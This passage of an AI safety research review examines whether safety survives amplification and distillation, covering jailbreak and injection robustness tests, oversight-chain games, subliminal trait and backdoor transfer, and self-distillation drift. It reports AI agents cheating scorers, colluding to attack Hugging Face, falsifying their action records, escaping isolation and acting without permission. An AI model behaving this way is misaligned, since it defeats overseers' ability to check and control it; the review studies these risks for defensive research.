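Watts and Sokol prove that enough checking can reduce failures as far as one likes if some safe response has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this condition when the number of possible responses is enormous. A capable model trying to mislead the checkers would look for responses that violate it.

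### Thinking time and attacks

Security amplification is supposed to make a system harder to attack by giving it more computation. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested a related claim in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (2025). They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They varied how long the models could reason and did not train them against any of the attacks.

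In the simplest tests, the model received an arithmetic problem and an instruction to ignore a marked passage. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. Others used an AI attacker that learned from up to 25 failed attempts. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate generally approached zero as the model's thinking time increased. Instructions hidden in web pages also stopped working in most settings.

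Forty people then attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking time, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful attacks at each level, and Zaremba and colleagues also tested each level against the 80 attacks collected at the other four.

| Thinking time | Level 1 (least) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
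| Share of attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

More thinking helped, but the most demanding setting only doubled the attackers' work. On Christiano's scale, where each additional bit doubles the search needed to find an attack, that is a gain of about one bit. The comparison is crude because skilled people do not search at random. Still, a scheme that has to withstand highly capable attackers would need far larger gains, and those gains would have to persist after distillation.

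More thinking did not help in some tests. An AI attacker seeking information that could assist with crimes or other harm succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. It usually removed any sign of bad intent, for example by presenting the request as educational. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's policy, since answering the reworded question may not break the policy. That explanation is reasonable, but it shows a limit that matters for amplification. Longer thinking helps a model apply a clear rule, but an assistant must often judge its user's wishes without one.

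A little more thinking sometimes made an attack more successful, because the models needed some computation to work out that the attacker wanted the answer multiplied by seven, and more to reliably ignore the request. An attack that prompted the model to think less worked well against o1-mini and less well against o1-preview. When attackers could directly optimise the numbers that represent the input inside the model, with no limit on the size of those numbers, they soon succeeded almost every time.

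These experiments support the amplification step only for a limited kind of security. A reasoning model reads the whole input, including the attack, while meta-execution would divide the input so that no copy of the model receives the dangerous part. The results suggest that careful reasoning can defeat many attacks even without that protection, but the experiments do not test whether dividing the input would work better.

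### Chains of overseers

The induction also needs each trusted system to supervise a more capable successor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain of this kind would succeed. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, called the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, called Houdini:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
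- In Debate, a judge decides which of two models is arguing for the correct answer.
- In Backdoor Code, a model hides a malfunction in a program, and the Guard inspects the program for it.
- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to contain it.

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings, one as Guard and one as Houdini, on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win ten games out of eleven. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to the model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

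In Debate and Wargames, greater capability helped Guards but did little for Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, it helped Houdinis more than it helped Guards, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because their working backdoors were harder to notice.

Engels and colleagues estimated a chain's chance of success by dividing the gap in ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini into n equal steps. A Houdini that loses becomes the next Guard, and the chain succeeds only if the Guard wins at every step. With the best choice of n and a total gap of 400 points, the predicted success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. A judge who guesses would win half of all single debates, so even the Debate figure is barely above chance. Larger gaps generally gave lower rates.

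Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard but add more games that it can lose. Let g be the total gap, and let a be the Guard's rating advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. If both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability, Engels and colleagues' formula for the whole chain becomes

(1/(1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400)))ⁿ.

For a total gap of 400 points, this gives the following chances of success.

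| Guard's advantage at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% | 31% |
| 800 | 91% | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| 1,200 | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Adding rounds lowers the chance of success unless the Guard has an advantage over Houdini when the two are equally able. Even then, only the first few added rounds help, because after that the extra games add more risk than the smaller gaps remove. For a chain of 50 rounds to have a 99% chance of success, the Guard's rating would have to be about 1,480 points above Houdini's in every round. These results qualify the idea that developers can make the induction safe just by making each round small.

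Engels and colleagues played only single steps and multiplied the results, so the figures are predictions that assume the rounds are independent. In a real chain, a corrupted Guard could make later failures more likely. The Houdinis were also prompted to oppose the Guards, and their behavior may not predict that of a model that acquired such a goal in training.

In amplification, the overseer would be a team of copies with H's help, whereas these Guards had no team to amplify them. A good team would have a higher rating than any of its members, and the formula gives the margin it would need. Measuring the team's actual margin in games like these would test whether amplification produces overseers strong enough for the next distillation.

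## Experiments on distillation: which traits the student inherits

The distillation step is the claim that if the team has S, the model trained on its answers has S too. Experiments that compare students with their teachers show that this claim can fail. A student can inherit traits that its training data do not show, and it can become less safe even though every training example looks safe. It can also be safer than its teacher if it fails to inherit a dangerous ability that the teacher concealed. In most of these experiments the teacher is a single model with no person helping it, so they test distillation without amplification.

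### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a language model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded answers containing anything except numbers and trained another copy of the original model on the rest, without the instruction about owls. Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that this student then chose the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% without this training. Students also acquired violent tendencies from data that never mentioned violence.

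Cloud and colleagues concluded that, for number sequences, the effect requires teacher and student to start from the same base model. However, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found weak transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes a reason why the base model matters. A preference for owls slightly changes how likely the teacher is to produce each number, in a way that depends on accidents of its weights. In a student with the same weights, the changed numbers can also be associated with owls, but in another network they may correspond to nothing in particular.

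Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simple case. Let θ be the weights that both models start from, and θ + Δ the teacher's weights after it has acquired a trait. Let J record how much each weight affects the outputs that the student will imitate. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by about ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

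Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The result cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs the engineers use. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small step of gradient descent, the student's step strengthens the same trait, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the imitated outputs (JΔ = 0).

Real distillation takes many steps, but the theorem's guarantee covers only the first, as Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. J changes as the student's weights change, so later steps may move the student in a different direction. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over a whole training run. Their network had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned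 to recognise digits. The student had the same starting weights and learned only to match the three spare outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of digits on average, where guessing would give 10%.

Kitkana and Arora also removed from each training step the part that would improve digit recognition. Accuracy dropped to 10%, but the student still matched the teacher's spare outputs equally well. Two students can therefore imitate a teacher equally closely even if only one has the teacher's ability, and researchers cannot tell which from the training loss. The removal worked only because the experimenters knew which trait to look for. A milder method, which held the student close to its starting behaviour early in training, still left it with 49% accuracy.

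How much of a trait the student inherits depends on what it imitates. In another of Zhang and Chen's experiments, the teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student imitated only its answers about digits. A small, simple network acquired about 41% of the teacher's rate of confusion, and convolutional networks, a standard design for images, acquired almost none.

### When the effect appears

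In the owl experiment, the trait came from an instruction, so the teacher's weights had not changed and the theorem does not apply directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers weakly pushes the student's activations in the same direction.

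The paper found no such effect in three open models when all their weights were trained. The effect did appear with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on its rank. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was weak at both very low and very high ranks, and concluded that it was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

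Feng and colleagues attribute the weak results at low ranks to poorly chosen learning rates. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and declined steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Students with all their weights trained needed far more data to show the effect, but it kept growing as distinct new examples were added. A large distillation run would use much more data, so the 3% figure is only weak evidence that its student would not inherit such a trait.

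Penalties that keep a student's weights close to their starting point also made transfer stronger, although developers use them to prevent unwanted side effects of training. Feng and colleagues suggest that the penalties favour simple solutions, and that a love of cats explains the numbers more simply than a long list of preferences among digits.

An inherited trait may also show only in certain contexts. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, with an opening instruction that described the student as ChatGPT. When the test used the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers. With no opening instruction, it mentioned them in 13%, close to the original model's 9%, and with an instruction that described it as Qwen, in less than 1%. A developer who tested the student only in the last two contexts would have concluded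 that it had not inherited the preference for wolves.

The traits in these experiments are mostly trivial, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students inherited a backdoor and a tendency to hack when working as agents. It describes these results as proof that such transfer is possible, and says they are sensitive to the exact set-up.

### What this means for the distillation step

Inspecting the training data therefore does not show what the student will learn from it. If A[n] slightly favours one airline, engineers could delete every answer that mentions flights, and A[n+1] might still acquire the preference from answers about lunch orders. Rewording the answers may not help either. Rewording weakens transfer through number sequences, but *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the meaning of the text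 opposed the trait.

Distillation by reward has the same problem. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with a preference judged a student's answers on unrelated material, and the student acquired the preference from the scores alone. The paper detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different base model from the student. In amplification, the judge is a team of copies of A[n], and A[n+1] will often have the same base model as A[n].

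The other consequence favours the induction. The theorem does not distinguish good traits from bad ones, and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the teacher determines the direction of transfer while the data determine its size. A cooperative teacher might therefore pass on more of its cooperativeness than its answers show. If so, the distillation step is safer than the transfer bounds from learning theory suggest, because those bounds do not restrict a student's behaviour on inputs that never occurred in training.

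This help is limited because H has no weights for the student to share. The channel can carry traits of A[n], but H's judgement reaches A[n+1] only through the visible answers. H's instructions could also be a hazard. For example, H may tell one copy of A[n] to play a fraudster so that the team can test its reply to a suspicious email. The owl experiment gives some reason to suspect that the team's answers could carry traces of that role into A[n+1].

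### A student that starts from nothing

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied the reverse case, in which the teacher has an ability that its answers do not reveal. Developers sometimes try to make a model unlearn something dangerous, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. Standard methods usually suppress the ability without removing it, so a few more training steps can bring it back.

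The first experiment shows that a student can match its teacher's behaviour and still retain an ability the teacher lacks. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages. One student started as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both came to match their teacher almost perfectly. When both were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual student recovered the language quickly because its weights had preserved the ability, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did.

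Developers do not normally have a teacher that never learned the dangerous material. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with three standard methods, and trained a student with random starting weights to imitate each resulting model. The students kept the wanted behaviour and were safer than their teachers in one respect, because they were much harder to retrain in Korean. The same approach worked for suppressed multiplication and division, though less well when the suppression had been poor.

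Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the teacher's weights partially and repairing the damage by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the original to replace. A larger α made the unwanted ability harder to recover but took more training to repair. At its strongest, the method was as resistant as training a new model on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation. Results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, on a test of knowledge related to weapons. There the method cost about five points on a test of general knowledge, and other methods offered similar trade-offs.

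### How to choose the starting weights

Taken together, the two lines of work suggest that the student's starting weights affect how much it inherits beyond the behaviour it imitates.

| Starting weights of A[n+1] | Hidden traits of A[n], good or bad | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| A[n] itself | Present from the start, and training may not remove them | Lowest |
| The base model that A[n] came from | May pass through unrelated data | Low |
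| A[n] with some weights replaced by noise | Weaker as the noise increases | Intermediate |
| Random | Mostly lost, if they leave no trace in the answers | Highest |

The proof favours a shared start because it assumes that A[n] has S, including any parts of S that no test can detect, and a shared start gives those parts a chance to survive. But developers have direct evidence only about how A[n] behaves on inputs they have tried. If they suspect a hidden defect, a random start is safer. With a random start, however, A[n+1] also loses any good disposition of A[n] that the answers fail to express, and its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs then depends on whatever training happens to produce.

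Starting the student from random weights has two other limits. First, Lee and colleagues tested hidden abilities, and a hidden goal might behave differently, since the student could learn it from the teacher's answers if it affects them even slightly. Second, as with backdoor defences based on relearning, similar training could produce a harmful goal again.

### Safety that the student loses

Developers often use distillation to give a new skill to a student that is already safe, but this may make the student less safe. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained existing open models on the written reasoning of its R1 model. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a model distilled this way was less safe than the original open model in every safety test, and recommended further safety training after such distillation.

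This result shows that a student's existing safety cannot make up for what the teacher lacks. It does not show the induction failing, because the teacher, R1, did not have S either. The same study found R1 much less safe than o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. It also found risks in R1's written reasoning that did not appear in the final answers. A student that imitates the reasoning could learn from those passages, whereas in the original amplification scheme A learns only the team's answers.

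Training on harmless material can still make a model less safe. In *Self-jailbreaking* (2026), Yong and Bach found that after harmless reasoning training, models can generate arguments for answering requests they would otherwise refuse. One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. If a model normally begins with "I can't help" and training on other material changes that opening, it may have no further safeguard.

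In an older example, from image classification, an attacker can often make a classifier give the wrong answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2020), Goldblum and colleagues trained small networks to imitate larger ones that resisted such attacks. When they used only ordinary images, some students inherited much of the resistance and others little. They then altered the images during training and trained the student to match the teacher's answers on the originals. These students resisted attacks better than networks of the same design trained to resist them without a teacher. Students inherited the resistance reliably only when their training included altered images, which engineers could generate automatically. Engineers have no equally simple way to generate every situation that might tempt an assistant to deceive its user.

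### Copies of copies

An inductive safety argument requires distillation to work many times in a row. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each model in a series on the output of the one before. The models first lost rare kinds of output, and later ones produced repetitive or meaningless text.

Rare behaviour can be lost by chance when each model learns from a sample of its predecessor's answers. Suppose one in 1,000 of the assistant's answers asks the client to confirm an unusual payment, and engineers train each new model on 3,000 answers from its predecessor. The chance that a given sample contains no such request is about 5%. If each student otherwise keeps the behaviour at its original frequency, the chance of drawing at least one such sample in 50 rounds is about 92%. After that, no later model has an example to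 learn from. Amplification has some protection because H takes part in every round and can ask for confirmation again.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse results from discarding the old data. They analysed a model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, where each fit adds an average squared error of v. If each generation trains only on the output of the last, the error after n generations is nv. If it trains on the original data and all output so far, the latest batch makes up only 1/n of the total, so generation n adds just v/n². The total error then stays below

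v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = vπ²/6,

or about 1.64v. After 50 generations, discarding old data gives an error of 50v, and keeping it gives one of 1.63v.

Keeping old data is harder in amplification because A[50] is supposed to be better than A[1], and training on early answers from weaker teams could hold it back. H's own answers, the equivalent of the original data, cover only questions that H could handle alone. The calculation also assumes that each generation's errors are random. If every generation errs in the same direction, the errors do not average out.

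### Drift over rounds of self-training

Safety can drift in this systematic way. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. Training made the model less safe. It gave safe responses 63.5% of the time after reinforcement learning and 52.25% after imitation learning. Bad training data did not seem to be the cause, which fits the view that safety training is shallow and that later training for other purposes can overwrite it.

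*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) tested repetition more directly. In self-distillation, the teacher and the student are the same model, but the teacher receives some extra text. The student learns to respond as the teacher does without seeing that text, and then becomes the teacher for the next update. Each update resembles a very small round of amplification and distillation, with the extra text in place of the team.

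The experiments used 20 harmful requests that the starting models refused. The extra text was a fixed remark, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Neither remark made the starting models more likely to help with harmful requests. After repeated self-distillation with "Excellent", Qwen3 14B's compliance with harmful requests on a separate test, SORRY-Bench, rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4 14B's rose from 26% to 94%. Performance on mathematics and on following instructions held up. When the remark was "Do not help with my request", compliance did not rise.

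Abdel Sadek and colleagues also replaced the fixed remark with feedback from a simulated user who accepted and praised refusals. The table gives the highest compliance they reported for Qwen3 14B in each set-up. In one form of training, the student learned from answers the teacher wrote. In the other, the student wrote the answers itself and learned how the teacher would have continued at each word.

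| Training requests and extra text | Teacher writes the answers | Student writes the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, fixed remark | 97% | 73% |
| Harmful requests, simulated user | 64% | 55% |
| Specially selected harmless requests, fixed remark | 83% | 53% |

In these experiments, the damage was smaller when the student wrote the answers, but some drift remained. DAgger, an imitation algorithm that trains a student on the situations its own actions lead to, relies on the same idea.

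Larger models drifted further. In the Qwen3 family, compliance fell slightly in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion). Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to the extra text, which gives the student more to absorb. If this pattern continues, it is a problem for an inductive safety argument in which later models are supposed to be more capable.

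They also suggest how the drift builds up. The remark slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, the student learns the change, and adding the remark again changes them further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model complies with a harmful request 0.1% of the time, and each round multiplies the odds of complying by 1.105. After one round it complies 0.11% of the time, after 50 rounds 13%, and after 100 rounds 96%. Comparing each model with A[0] would reveal the trend much sooner than comparing it with its predecessor, which would show almost no difference in the early rounds.

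This drift may not happen in every loop. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause it, and the harmless requests that did came from a search that used an already misaligned model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also reported the stage of training at which each model was most harmful, leaving out models whose answers had become meaningless. No person or amplified team checked the model between updates. An overseer that compared successive models could have stopped the process if it had known what to measure.

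None of these experiments measures rare, severe failures. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, and the other safety test in the study, StrongREJECT, has 313. Even if a student refused all 440, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of complying with such requests would be almost 0.7%. Nief and colleagues collected 5,000 answers in each test, but to only 50 prompts. The safety tests also score written answers to openly harmful requests, so they would not detect a student that refuses all of these but sends the client's password to a stranger after one particular email.

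## Observations from developers: models that help train and check their successors

Developers now use existing models for both of A[n]'s jobs in the scheme, helping to produce a new model's training signal and helping to judge the result. Anthropic wrote in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) that its most capable models were contributing to the development of their successors. OpenAI recommends using AI agents alongside manual review to clean up training data, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. People still direct the work. OpenAI said in a September post that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

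This only partly resembles amplification and distillation, in which everything A[n+1] learns comes from a team that includes H. In reinforcement learning with automatic graders, a model can earn reward for strategies that no person or earlier model proposed. Developers use the older model mostly for engineering, grading or testing, and less as an example to imitate. Its faults can still reach the new model through a badly designed task, a lenient grade or a missed defect, so an inductive safety argument must still show that safety carries over from one model to the next. Most of the evidence comes from the developers, who also chose the tests.

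### Automated alignment researchers

In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an agent that reduced safety failures in language models with little human help. A larger study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that correct ten kinds of failure in other models:

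- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy);
- stating something the model "knows" to be false (deception);
- making claims that a source does not support;
- answering confidently when it should signal uncertainty;
- taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage;
- exploiting a proxy for the goal (reward hacking);
- complying with harmful requests disguised to get past safety training;
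- following instructions hidden in material it is processing;
- letting a person's demographic group influence its answers;
- revealing private information.

Five copies of Claude worked in parallel on each failure. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote the code and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five copies could read it before their next attempt. The copies repeated this for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions, and they were not allowed to train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

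For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that achieved 80% on two benchmarks and 0% on a third scored zero overall. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

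The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved a benchmark that Claude had not been told about, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Results from optimising for a single benchmark did not carry over.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and Claude's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upwards. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore do not treat the results as a direct comparison. They also gave Claude some of the human ideas as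 starting points, which made no clear difference.

The way the small models improved is more informative for the induction than the contest with people. About 74% of the methods used training material that the small model had generated itself. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, repeated self-distillation made models less safe, but here an outside process chose what to reinforce and measured the result each time. Training on a model's own output can evidently improve or damage its safety, depending on what selects the output.

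These experiments mostly used a strong model to correct much weaker ones, but the inductive argument requires a weaker model to correct a stronger one. In an early attempt at this, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable on a general index (158 points against 156). Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

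This is the closest of these results to an inductive step, but it supports only a weak version of S. The unfinished model had already received some alignment training, the gap in ability was small, and the audit was the same measure that Sonnet 5 was optimizing. The study also did not test whether such gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They would have to survive it for an induction to work, because every round adds new abilities after the last correction.

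A monitoring system also flagged 39 of the study's 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as attempts to cheat. In 26 of these, Claude resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The study did not report any of the flagged methods as its best. However, the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and copies of one model tend to miss the same things. If it caught only half of the cheating, the true rate would be nearly 5%. Chen, Wen and Kirchner add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

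### Handing oversight to AI systems

Benchmarks can guide this kind of correction only when people already know what failure to measure. Some researchers want to go further and hand the whole job of making later systems safe to AI. They argue that people do not have to solve alignment for systems far more capable than themselves. People only have to build one AI agent that meets three conditions:

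1. It is not seriously misaligned while pretending to be aligned.
2. It looks very competent and safe in tests.
3. It seems likely to keep its safety properties as well as it would if people stayed involved.

Such an agent could then oversee its successor at least as well as people could if they had much more time. The argument depends mostly on the third condition. Like S*, the safety property that covers successors, this condition moves the difficulty into the base case.

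An iterated version of the argument uses amplification directly. Suppose an agent can do what a researcher would do in three months. Many copies of it might together produce what the researcher would do in six months, and engineers could train a new agent to match their combined output. If each round doubled the time, ten rounds would produce an agent that can do what the researcher would do in 256 years.

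Critics answer that many copies working for three months cannot in general replace one person working for six. Some computations have to happen in sequence, and extra copies speed them up only if the number of copies grows exponentially. If the copies work one after another, each has to pass on everything it has learned in a limited set of notes. A mathematician who has spent three months on a proof may sense which approaches will fail but be unable to write this down for a replacement. Splitting the work into steps small enough to need no such understanding brings back the objection that safe members can form an unsafe group.

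The proponent who sketched this version conceded much of that. He meant the sketch to show how safety could pass through several hand-overs, and did not expect the method to be efficient. He expected developers to train agents mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, then add some training under human oversight for other tasks. These agents would train their successors in much the same way until they found a better method, possibly a form of distillation with a mathematical proof of correctness.

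A harder objection is that if people cannot tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones, it is unclear how they could train an AI system to give good ones. Suppose a foundation holds an essay contest on what it gets wrong about AI risk, and the judges always pick an essay that says the risk is even smaller than the foundation thinks. A model trained on their decisions would learn to write reassuring essays, whether or not the arguments in them were good.

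The proponent responded by proposing to train agents on how people improve their opinions, instead of on the opinions themselves. Developers would check whether an agent responds to new evidence as the most reasonable people do, then let it think for much longer than people can. This is an improvement, since people can often recognise a sensible change of mind on a question they have not settled. But developers can best check how an agent changes its mind on questions whose answers eventually become known. The habit may not carry over to judging a more capable successor, because of the same problem of unfamiliar inputs that limits distillation.

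*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) analyses a plan with the same inductive form, in which Agent N and human researchers work out how to align Agent N+1. The plan could fail because Agent 0 sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a solution, in which case developers at least know they have failed and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned with a case in which no agent is hostile, but the research and safety assessment look convincing and contain a systematic error that neither people nor agents notice. Agent N+1 then helps align Agent N+2.

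They expect such errors because alignment research includes many loosely defined tasks whose results are hard to judge. Anthropic's automated researchers succeeded on measurable failures, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose partly because such failures are safer to automate. That success is therefore little evidence about the judgements on which a hand-over would depend.

### A group of about 1,200 agents

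In July 2026, OpenAI evaluated hacking skills using tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents began to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it.

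The group divided its work in a way that nobody at OpenAI had designed. One agent assigned work to many others, which passed parts of it on. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Amplification is meant to produce this kind of gain in capability, but here there was no matching gain in safety.

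The incident is better as evidence for Christiano's worry about selection within a group than as a clean counterexample to the amplification step, because the members were not safe to begin with. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the others. There was also no H to divide up the work and check the answers.

It also shows how badly a vote can do when failures spread between agents. If H had chosen three of the 1,200 agents at random, there would have been about a 62% chance that at least two had taken part in the attack. The figure does not apply to agents in general, because these were a small and unrepresentative part of those OpenAI launched. But an overseer who draws advisers from a group whose members share messages will get that group's failure rate.

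Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked. Such alterations could mislead H in any scheme where H judges a team by reading what its members did. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and lacked data on a small part of the relevant activity. They also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they described these agents as often unreliable.

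An experiment can compare teams with individuals more directly than an incident can. Anthropic's *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* gave AI agents a common goal and found the result stated in its title. This supports the view that H's way of combining the copies needs its own safety argument.

### What OpenAI wants before training continues

Two months after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as a goal and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release.

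The documentation must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague must also write a dissenting report, looking for weaknesses in the safety case and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

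These requirements correspond only loosely to the three parts of the induction.

| Part of the induction | Nearest requirement | Why it is not enough for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The first model is safe | A safety case before each run | The case may rest on containment, not on the model's own aims |
| The amplified team is safe | People and AI agents review training data and repair faulty tasks | Reviewers can repair only the faults they recognise |
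| The newly trained model is safe | Developers monitor its actions and track whether it recognises tests | Monitoring can miss rare failures and failures of an unknown kind |

The largest difference is that OpenAI does not assume the inductive hypothesis. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during training, so it depends heavily on isolating the model. It has teams of its strongest models test the isolation by trying to escape.

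This creates a smaller inductive problem. A more capable A[n+1] might escape even if A[n] cannot, so developers have to repeat the test as ability grows. The test also assumes that A[n] really tries to escape. If it hides a weakness it has found, the isolation will wrongly appear secure.

Isolation has failed at least once since July. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

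Under one of the September guidelines, developers should be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as generating data or grading answers, so that they can remove its effects on later models, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. Tracing data by its origin can also catch faults that inspecting the data would miss, as in subliminal learning. But developers can use the records only after they discover that the earlier model was misaligned, and retraining every model it influenced could be very expensive.

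A recent case shows that safety can decline between successive models even when developers are looking for it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. OpenAI hoped to retrain the same base model. Buhl and colleagues' safety case based on debate tolerates some errors, but it depends on this kind of recovery. Recovery was possible here because the decline was large enough for ordinary tests to detect.

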